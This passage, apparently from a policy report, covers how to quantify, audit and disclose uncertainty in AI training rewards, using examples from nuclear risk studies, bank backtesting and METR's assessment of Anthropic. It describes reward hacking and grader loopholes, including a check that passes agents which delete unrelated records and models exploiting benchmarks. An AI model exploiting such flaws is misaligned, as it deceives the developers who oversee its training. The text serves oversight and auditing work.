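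Some readers also mistook the study's medians for means. The study mostly used lognormal distributions, whose long tail of high values makes the mean higher than the median. If the factor of 5 marks the middle 90% of the distribution, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. With a factor of 20, it would be about five times the median. A range that is too narrow can therefore make the average risk look too low.

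The nuclear industry's analysts accepted part of the criticism. They disagreed with the critics about the size of the risk but did not defend the published error range as wide enough. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 but that the mean risk was probably 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the predictions with operating experience, cites an industry report that called the bounds "perhaps understated", though not necessarily by much.

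The commission's chairman sent its response to Congress on 18 January (Hendrie 1979). The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out the study only with the critical review attached, and to check which earlier decisions had relied on the study. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or types of accident if they took the criticisms into account. Lewis and colleagues had called the underlying method sound and recommended using it more widely.

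About ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Over the 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience that Lewis and colleagues cite, the chance of at least one melt would be about 3% at the study's central estimate and 15% at the top of its range. The accident is therefore weak evidence that the rate was higher than the study estimated, and one accident cannot show how much higher.

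### Incredible certitude

Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, argues that policy analysts often give no range. He uses "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too strong to believe. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Analysts are tempted to make them anyway because they also produce more definite answers.

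Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills before Congress will cost. In March 2010, its director wrote that President Obama's health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The 25-page letter gave no range for this figure, and The New York Times reported it without question. For the following decade, the CBO gave what it called a broad range, between 0.25% and 0.5% of national income. Manski objects that the estimate for the first ten years was uncertain too.

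The $138 billion saving was also a small difference between large sums. The insurance provisions alone were projected to cost $940 billion, so if they had cost 15% more and nothing else had changed, the saving would have disappeared.

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls another economist telling him, "The client needs a point," meaning a single estimate rather than a range. He replies that most people make sensible probability judgments when asked, and he sees no reason to think policymakers are less able. He also considers a better defence of false certainty, that an accepted figure helps people coordinate. For example, members of Congress can argue about a bill without first arguing about its forecast. He thinks this justifies false certainty in limited contexts at most, and he worries that people will eventually stop accepting the Congressional Budget Office's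 figures.

He proposes that analysts first work out what the data show under weak, believable assumptions, and then show how much each stronger assumption adds. The CBO could publish a low and a high estimate, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes.

The same approach works for rewards. Suppose a developer has checked the graders behind 60% of its training episodes and found that 5% of the rewards in those episodes were wrong, but knows nothing about the other 40%.

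| Assumption about the unchecked 40% | Error rate across all episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% |
| At most three times the measured rate | 3% to 9% |
| The same as the measured rate | 5% |

The table leaves out sampling error, which would widen the range in every row. The range in the last row looks the most precise only because it depends on the strongest assumption. The range in the first row is too wide for most decisions, but it shows a regulator that checking the remaining graders would help far more than taking a larger sample from those already checked.

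### How readers react to a range

Many officials and scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

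Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. The researchers then tested 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people.

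Readers differed in ways these averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in some earlier studies, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. Most of the newer experiments used official statistics, and readers may be more suspicious when a company reports on its own product.

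In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The wider range did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain, which is the more worrying result for reward reports. The researchers suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide. If so, members of the public might react in much the same way to a grader error rate of 1% to 3% and one of 0% to 30%. A developer could help by stating the error rate at which it would have replaced the grader.

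In another of the experiments, putting "an estimated" before a number made no difference to how uncertain it seemed. A system card that calls its figures estimates may therefore fail to show readers that they are uncertain.

### What "likely" means to readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. Other organisations define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares such scales and shows that NATO uses "likely" to mean 60% to 90%.

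Readers often don't interpret the words as the panel intends. The European Food Safety Authority, which uses an adapted version of the panel's scale, summarises experiments on this by David Budescu and colleagues in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Participants gave numbers that were too low for the high-probability terms and too high for the low-probability ones, and giving them the panel's conversion table helped only slightly.

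Where the numbers appear seems to matter. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared, with 924 participants, four formats for the probability terms used by US intelligence agencies. Interpretations improved substantially only when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words.

Experts have the same problem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The researchers suggest that some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. An AI auditor could similarly read "unlikely" as one in ten for a formatting error and one in a million for a model disabling its monitors.

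Regulators and their advisers can also misjudge numerical ranges. When the commission published the Reactor Safety Study, it called the work "an objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. Lewis and colleagues later criticised the commission's staff for a "stubborn defense" of the control rod calculation. The staff had the expertise to question the range, but they were defending their own organisation's work.

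### Rating the evidence separately

An interval can be narrow because the evidence is good or because the analyst made strong assumptions. The IPCC tries to separate these cases by rating its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. It generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high, as *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* notes.

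For example, a developer might estimate that two graders each make mistakes in 2% to 4% of cases. The first estimate comes from independent doctors who checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers, and the second from staff who guessed based on experience with similar graders. Under the panel's approach, the developer would publish the first range with high confidence. For the second grader, it would describe the evidence and rate its confidence as low, probably without giving a range. The Reactor Safety Study could have similarly distinguished parts with long service records from the control rods.

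Readers can also confuse a scale for the quality of evidence with a scale for probability. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the panel should routinely use "more likely than not", since courts use that standard, and treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to that phrase. But evidence of medium quality could just as well point to a probability of 10%. A reader who merged the scales could therefore mistake a low probability for a high one.

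### Testing stated limits against events

Bank regulators use a different remedy, comparing a bank's stated loss limits with its actual losses. Each day, the bank's risk model estimates a limit that trading losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred (the 99% level). Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the breaches over 250 trading days. A count of 0 to 4 is green, 5 to 9 amber (formerly called yellow), and 10 or more red.

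An accurate model will average 2.5 breaches over this period but will sometimes have more by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four breaches, the probabilities are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, a total of 89.2%. So an accurate model will leave the green zone 10.8% of the time. Over ten separate years, it has about a 68% chance of doing so at least once.

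The test also tends to pass models that are slightly wrong, according to probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Share of days on which the limit truly holds | Average breaches in 250 days | Chance of staying green |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A model that has breaches twice as often as it should will still land in the green zone 44% of the time. The committee uses three zones because no single cut-off would reliably pass accurate models and fail all the inaccurate ones. An amber result normally raises the bank's capital requirement by increasing a multiplier from 1.50, its value in the green zone, to between 1.70 and 1.92. In the red zone the multiplier is 2.00, and the supervisor may ban the model.

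An auditor could test a claim about a grader in the same way. Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of the medical answers its grader rates highly are dangerous. If doctors check 250 of these answers at random and the auditor accepts up to four dangerous ones, the table's probabilities apply, so a grader with a true rate of 2% will pass 44% of the time. If doctors check 1,000 answers and the auditor accepts up to 15 dangerous ones, a grader with a true rate of exactly 1% would fail about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time.

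Banks have an advantage here because they find out each day how much they lost, whereas a wrongly rewarded answer may go unnoticed until an expert reads it. The auditor would therefore have far fewer results, and each would cost more.

### When the interval becomes a target

If a regulator approves graders based on an interval, developers have a reason to improve the interval rather than the grader. Suppose experts find that a grader was wrong on 12 of 200 answers, including 8 of the 40 answers about children. The regulator wants the top of the interval to be below 8%. All four rows in this table come from the same 12 mistakes.

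| Developer's choice | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| All 200 answers, 95% interval | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| All 200 answers, 68% interval | 4.5% to 7.9% |
| Five matching labels per answer, counted as 1,000 separate answers, 95% interval | 4.7% to 7.6% |
| Only the 160 answers about adults, 95% interval | 1.0% to 6.3% |

The first row fails and the others pass. The third row contains a statistical mistake, because five labels for one answer provide less information than labels for five different answers. The calculations in the second and fourth rows are correct but could still mislead a reader who overlooked the confidence level or the missing children.

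*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that researchers can try many analyses and keep the one with the "nicest" result. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this choice. Results can vary widely even when nobody is trying to get a particular answer. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, researchers tested one hypothesis on the same data with 1,253 models, and greater expertise did not make their results more alike. Choosing the analysis in advance, as drug trials do, would limit a developer's freedom to pick the best result, but it wouldn't show how different the result might have been under another reasonable plan.

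A developer could also make an ensemble agree more without making it more accurate. If a regulator limited how much the reward models could disagree, a developer could meet the limit by building them all from one pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models disagree less than models from separate runs. The interval would shrink because the models shared more of their errors.

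The Basel rules make some of these tactics harder. If a bank can't calculate its limit or its result for a day, the day counts as a breach, so the bank can't avoid a breach by losing data. It must also document and explain every breach. Exaggerating its risk would give a bank higher limits and fewer breaches, but it would also raise the bank's capital requirement, which costs money.

An AI regulator could discourage needlessly wide ranges with the interval score, a standard statistical measure. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by giving the range it believes. The regulator would need trustworthy later measurements to calculate the score, and it would have to choose the cases itself.

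### What readers infer from silence

A developer can also mislead readers by withholding an error range until it has a good one. Manski warns that when official statistics come without error ranges, some users may assume the statistics are accurate, and the rest have to guess how large the errors are.

The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study gave its core melt figure without an error range, which made the risk seem too certain. Lewis and colleagues criticised the summary for giving too little emphasis to uncertainty. An earlier government study, in 1957, had estimated the worst consequences of a reactor accident but not the probability, which experts then thought impossible to calculate. That omission may have made the risk seem too large. The Reactor Safety Study said that previous studies of extreme consequences had led people to expect worse accidents than it predicted.

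Readers can suspect error even when a number is published without a range. In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who saw no range rated the number's uncertainty at 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.78 for people who saw one. But without a range, they couldn't tell whether the error was 1% or 50%. That difference could determine whether an auditor investigates a grader.

People who repeat a published estimate can also leave out its range. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a study of the British debate on alcohol prices, reports that one academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35" but did want them to acknowledge that the figure came from a model. Even if a developer publishes a careful range, others may quote only its midpoint.

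When data are too weak for a useful range, Lewis and colleagues recommend stating the limits of knowledge without pressure to quantify them. If nobody has checked a grader on children's cases, the accurate report is "We have not tested this." In the experiments, admitting uncertainty in words reduced trust more than giving a range did, so a developer worried about its reputation may prefer to give a poorly supported range or say nothing.

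## What could a reward uncertainty report contain, and who should see it?

No standard format for reporting reward uncertainty seems to exist, but a developer could build one from existing proposals for documenting AI systems. The main results would fit on a page, but checking them would require much more information, including training records that developers usually keep secret. The public, auditors and regulators might therefore each receive a different version of the report.

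### Formats to build on

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest proposal to a reward uncertainty report. A Reward Report records what a system optimises for and the assumptions behind that choice, and the developer updates it as the system changes. The paper includes a completed report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and further examples on game playing, film recommendations and traffic control. It focuses mainly on how a system changes after release, rather than on the statistical error of a grader during training.

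In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A model card gives the finished model's results for different groups of people and explains how the developer calculated any variation in them, for example with confidence intervals. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a new card for each version of the model would not explain why the developer chose a learning method, what it expected from the method, or what evidence would prove it wrong.

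Casper and colleagues address the reward more directly in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They want developers to disclose how they chose and trained the people who gave feedback, how consistent those people's judgments were, how the reward model handles disagreement, and how it performed in tests, including deliberate attempts to break it. A developer could disclose all of this without giving an uncertainty interval for the reward.

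Newer proposals for AI evaluations set stricter standards for reporting numbers. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, researchers who publish a rate of reward hacking should state what they counted, whether the model could read the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a format for the records behind such a rate. Each card keeps the evidence from an episode together with the scoring rules, a list of what each score left out, and any redactions or limits on access.

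The standards bodies ISO and IEC have also worked on ISO/IEC TS 25223, a technical specification for quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. It concerns AI systems in general, so a developer would have to adapt it to training rewards.

### A completed report for a coding grader

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2,000 programming environments, each supplying the same number of episodes. The grader runs hidden tests on the model's code and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Programmers check 1,000 episodes from 50 of the environments and find that the grader was wrong in 60 episodes.

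| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of training episodes in which at least two of three programmers reject the grader's verdict |
| Grader | Hidden software tests, version 3 |
| Sampling | 50 environments chosen at random; 20 random episodes from each, half from each half of the run |
| Error rate | 60 of 1,000 (6%), with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 8.5% |
| Wrong passes and wrong fails | 48 of 600 passes (8%); 12 of 400 fails (3%) |
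| Results by task type | Fixing bugs, 15 of 500 (3%); adding features, 21 of 300 (7%); speeding up code, 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Results by training stage | First half, 20 of 500 (4%); second half, 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Test of coverage | The developer's advance 90% ranges contained the result in 40 of 50 environments |
| Known errors outside the interval | The tests ignore changes to unrelated files, and the programmers did not look for them |
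| Changes since the last report | New tests in 140 environments; same instructions for the programmers; previous error rate 5% |

The estimand comes first because every later figure depends on it. For example, the error rate would probably have been higher if the developer had counted an episode as wrong whenever at least one programmer objected.

Separate rates for wrong passes and wrong fails are more useful than an overall error rate. Passing bad code makes the model more likely to write such code again, while failing good code withholds a reward the model should have received. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), a study of automatic checks for AI agents, reviews research on how such mistakes affect training. In a simple mathematical model, training still moves in the right direction despite random mistakes, as long as right answers pass more often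 than wrong ones. Systematic wrong passes, however, can make progress stall or collapse. In one cited study, making half of the training checks too permissive lowered the model's true capability by seven points.

The breakdown by task type also gives more detail than the average. The error rate for speeding up code is four times the rate for fixing bugs, but it comes from only ten environments and has a 95% margin of error of nearly eight points. The developer has good reason to examine those tests but little basis for quoting 12% as an exact figure.

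The comparison between the two halves of the run is more precise because both halves contain the same 50 environments. An environment with unusually weak tests raises the error rate in both halves, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. The error rate rose by four points from the first half to the second, with a margin of error of about three points if the differences between environments stay constant during the run. The grader therefore probably did get worse as the model learned.

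The coverage test checks whether the developer estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Before the programmers started, the developer used its previous report to predict a range for the number of wrong verdicts in each environment. About 45 of the 50 ranges should have contained the result, but only 40 did. If the environments were independent, accurate ranges would produce ten or more misses only about 2.5% of the time, so the developer should widen its ranges. For a reward model trained on preferences, the developer could use the calibration errors in *RewardUQ* instead.

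The entry on unrelated files describes an error that the interval leaves out completely. In WorkArena, a set of office tasks for AI agents, a user who read the source code reported that the check for deleting a record would accept an agent that also deleted unrelated records. Programmers who looked only at the requested deletion would agree with the check. Developers can measure this kind of error by planting examples, but until they do, they can only describe it.

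Readers of the last field need both the old and new rates, because the ratio alone doesn't show how common the behavior is. *EvalSafetyGap* gives the example of two related DeepSeek models that exploited a benchmark in 0.6% and 13.9% of cases. The ratio is about 23, the same as for rates of 0.01% and 0.23%.

### How correlation widens the interval

If all 1,000 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be

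1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) = 1.5 percentage points

But the same tests grade all 20 episodes from an environment, so tests that miss a fault once will probably miss it again. The within-environment correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. If ρ is 0, a mistake on one episode doesn't make a mistake on another in the same environment more likely, and if ρ is 1, the grader gets either every episode in an environment right or every one wrong.

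Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict and m the number of episodes per environment. The variance of the number of mistakes in one environment has two parts. The m episodes contribute mσ², and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different episodes contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the environment's error rate:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey statistics since Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s. It is the factor by which correlation increases the variance. With 20 episodes per environment and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 episodes therefore carry as much information as 1,000 / 2.9, or about 345, independent ones, and the margin becomes

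1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 345) = 2.5 percentage points

The formula for an ensemble's effective number of judges has the same form.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but an auditor could estimate it from the number of mistakes in each environment. If the verdicts were independent, the error rates of the 50 environments would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points from chance alone. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 9 points. Software tests could have a much higher correlation because they grade every run of a task template in the same way, as *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* points out. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 episodes would be equivalent to only 95 independent ones, and the margin would be 4.8 points.

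Checking more episodes from the same 50 environments would help little. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million episodes would carry no more information than 500 independent ones, and the margin would stay above two points. Checking two episodes from each of 500 environments would bring the margin back to 1.5 points without adding to the original 1,000 episodes. But each check would take longer, because the programmers would have to learn ten times as many tasks.

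The margin also depends on what the environments represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published in 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the larger pool the questions represent. The margin here is 2.5 points because the 50 environments represent 2,000. If the developer had only ever used these 50, the differences between them would not be sampling error, and the margin would fall to 1.4 points. A developer could get a narrower interval by switching populations without disclosing it, which is another reason to state the estimand first.

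Programmers make mistakes too. NIST's older guidance on laboratory measurements, Technical Note 1297, suggests one way to include them. It calls an uncertainty Type A if the scientist calculates it with statistics, and Type B if it comes from another source, such as experience with similar instruments. The scientist expresses both as standard deviations, adds their squares and takes the square root. The sampling error in the example has a standard deviation of 1.28 points. If the developer judges that the programmers' mistakes add 1 point, then

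√(1.28² + 1²) = 1.62

Doubling this gives a margin of about 3.2 points. The second figure is a judgment, so the developer should publish both margins and explain how it arrived at the 1 point. This method would work badly for the unrelated files, because nobody has a basis for estimating the size of that error.

### How an auditor could check the figures

An auditor should choose the episodes, drawing a random sample only after the developer has supplied a complete list of them and a digital fingerprint of each record that would expose any later change. Missing records make the error rate less certain. If the auditor asks for 1,000 episodes and receives 950, of which 57 are wrong, the error rate among those 950 is 6%. The rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 5.7% to 10.7%, depending on the 50 missing episodes. The list of omissions in a rollout card would help the auditor see whether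 the developer had lost those episodes to a crash or had filtered them out.

The people who relabel the sample should not know what the grader decided. *POSEIDON* (2026), a project that turns scientific code into training environments, has a procedure that an auditor could adapt. Three reviewers with research experience, including at least one expert in the relevant field, assess whether each environment is valid. They don't see the automatic checker's result or its confidence score, and they discuss disagreements only after all three have recorded their decisions. A senior reviewer settles any disagreements that remain, and the project records those decisions separately. The reviewers assess environments rather than individual rewards, but the same precautions would work for single episodes.

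A fresh sample will rarely give exactly the developer's figure. Suppose the auditor checks 400 episodes, two from each of 200 new environments, and finds 44 wrong, or 11%. If that is five points above the developer's figure and the margin of error on the difference is about four points, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had found 8%, the two results would be compatible.

The auditor also has to check episodes that the grader passed. A developer that checked only failed episodes would learn how often it withheld a deserved reward, but not how often it rewarded bad work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who examined 150 fail verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong, but did not audit passes.

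Repeating the whole estimate with other random seeds, the numbers that control a computer's random choices, shows how much the result depends on luck. A new seed selects different environments and episodes, and for a trained grader it can also change the starting point of training. Even if nothing is wrong, a second estimate of the same size will fall inside the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates contain sampling error and the interval accounts for the error in only one. A single repeat outside the interval is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but five out of five would be hard to explain by chance.

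The auditor should take extra episodes from the end of training, when the model has had the most time to find weaknesses in the grader, and should examine the highest-reward episodes more closely than a random sample would. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how a developer checked the three highest-scoring sessions in each of 147 environments. The team reconstructed the graded work from the edit history and checked what it did. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant the model was giving one constant answer. These checks are good at finding faults, but they can't replace the random sample.

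The auditor can also change the prompts or the style of the answers and see whether a reward model's judgments hold up. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested this with ten kinds of change. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B showed statistically significant effects under four of them in one set of results, while the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model showed none. An average error rate on unchanged prompts could hide that difference.

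### A public summary, a confidential annex or a regulatory filing

The completed table for the coding grader could be public, but nearly all of the checks also require the episodes, the tests and the programmers' labels.

| | Public summary | Confidential annex for auditors | Filing with a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Error rates and intervals by broad task type; known faults; share of training with unchecked graders | Episodes, labels, tests, counts for each environment, abandoned analyses | The summary, the auditor's findings, and results on cases the regulator chose |
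| What the reader can do | Compare models and question the developer | Relabel, recalculate and look for omissions | Compare companies, demand more evidence and act on it |
| Main weakness | Readers must trust the developer | Everyone else must trust the auditor | The regulator needs expert staff and legal powers |

The public summary requires the developer to reveal the least confidential information, and outside researchers can use it immediately. Its most valuable figure may be the share of training that used unchecked graders, since that shows how much of the training the other figures apply to.

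*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that the auditor add a report describing its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The report should also list anything the auditor excluded and explain why, including cases where the company denied access. Other auditors with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. Outsiders should get a redacted or summarised version. For the coding grader, the public could read "We relabelled 400 episodes and found a higher error rate than the developer did" without seeing any of the code.

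A filing is the only one of the three that can lead directly to an order. But a regulator gains little from the annex if it has no staff who can analyse it, and with only the summary it is hardly better off than the public. It may be most practical for the auditor to do the detailed work and for the regulator to have the right to inspect it. The regulator's existing legal powers would determine whether it could insist on this arrangement.

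### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, shows how this arrangement can work and where it fails. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The reviewers had to judge an uncertain quantity from confidential training data, as a reward auditor would, although the assessment was not about rewards.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

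The public part of the evidence was a trend in combined benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the first interval would have ruled out values that METR considered plausible. Reward reports likewise need to separate the calculated interval from the results under other assumptions.

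According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

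That right is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know where the gaps are, but they still can't judge whether METR read the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. This gap can be avoided. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

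METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. Brinsa reports that the public version in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

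This is the best argument for a confidential annex. "Less than 2" and "about 2, possibly more" are both defensible descriptions of the same estimate, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference from the public text. A developer would have the same choice of wording if a grader's estimated error rate were 4.9% and the limit were 5%.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons then tried to see the redacted evidence, writing to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from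 the public, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction seems right. Publishing the evidence could help competitors, which is a reason to withhold it from the public. It is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a public body that can keep it confidential, though every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. Under a voluntary arrangement, the committee has to ask the company for access, and the company decides who may see the evidence.

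Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, believes that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. If evaluators publish only a verdict, she argues, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR left its prompts and code out of an earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

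Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more pragmatic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. That is reasonable for a first assessment that a company allows voluntarily, but it would be a poor permanent rule because companies would learn that they can always offer access while keeping control of the evidence.

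### Cost, trade secrets and exploitation

Checking the coding grader would take 1,500 hours if three programmers each spent half an hour on each of 1,000 episodes. At $100 an hour, that would cost $150,000. A developer with 300 graders would spend $45 million to check them all this way.

The developer can get most of the benefit for far less money. Using a third programmer only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts, and if they disagree on 10% of episodes, the cost per grader falls to $105,000. A single sample of 1,000 episodes across all the graders would give a good estimate of the overall rate, but not a useful one for each grader. The developer could then pay for detailed checks only where a mistake would be dangerous or where a grader supplied a large share of the training.

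Automated screening can cover the rest. The *Avalon-M1* team ran an audit round every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Scripts searched for warning signs such as attempts to read the grader's files or download code from outside, and the team confirmed every finding in the original logs before acting on it. Such screening finds only known patterns, so people still have to check some episodes.

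Trade secrets are a harder problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. A list of environments would show competitors which skills a developer is working on, and the grader's code could save them months of work. An error rate for a category of tasks such as "fixing bugs" reveals much less. Anthropic already publishes rates of rewarded cheating, which suggests figures at this level of detail are not too sensitive to release.

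Some secrecy also harms safety. Cotra writes that researchers at AI companies study their competitors' public reports to learn how they handle practical problems, but that the reports are seldom detailed enough. If one developer discovers that login screens without passwords teach models to guess credentials, its competitors should find out before they make the same mistake. Describing that fault would help them build safer models and probably wouldn't help them much in building more capable ones.

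For the details that should stay private, Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Auditors can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, when they failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information and called both incidents near misses. A developer could lower this risk by keeping the annex on its own systems and letting auditors work there, as long as the developer couldn't change the records or watch which ones the auditors opened.

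The last objection is that people could exploit a published weakness. An attacker who learns that a coding grader ignored files unrelated to the task might try to make the finished model delete such files. Developers also train on public web pages, so later AI models might learn from a precise account of how to fool a grader.

Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing the details. A developer could likewise publish the type of fault and the share of episodes affected, but keep the working exploit in the annex until it has replaced the tests. However, new tests protect only the next training run. The existing model has already learned from the old tests, so waiting until every affected model is safe might delay publication of the exploit indefinitely.

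Users of the existing model need a warning before then, such as "This model sometimes changes files unrelated to your request", so that they know to keep backups and check its work. An attacker would learn little from the warning that they couldn't discover by using the product for a few hours.
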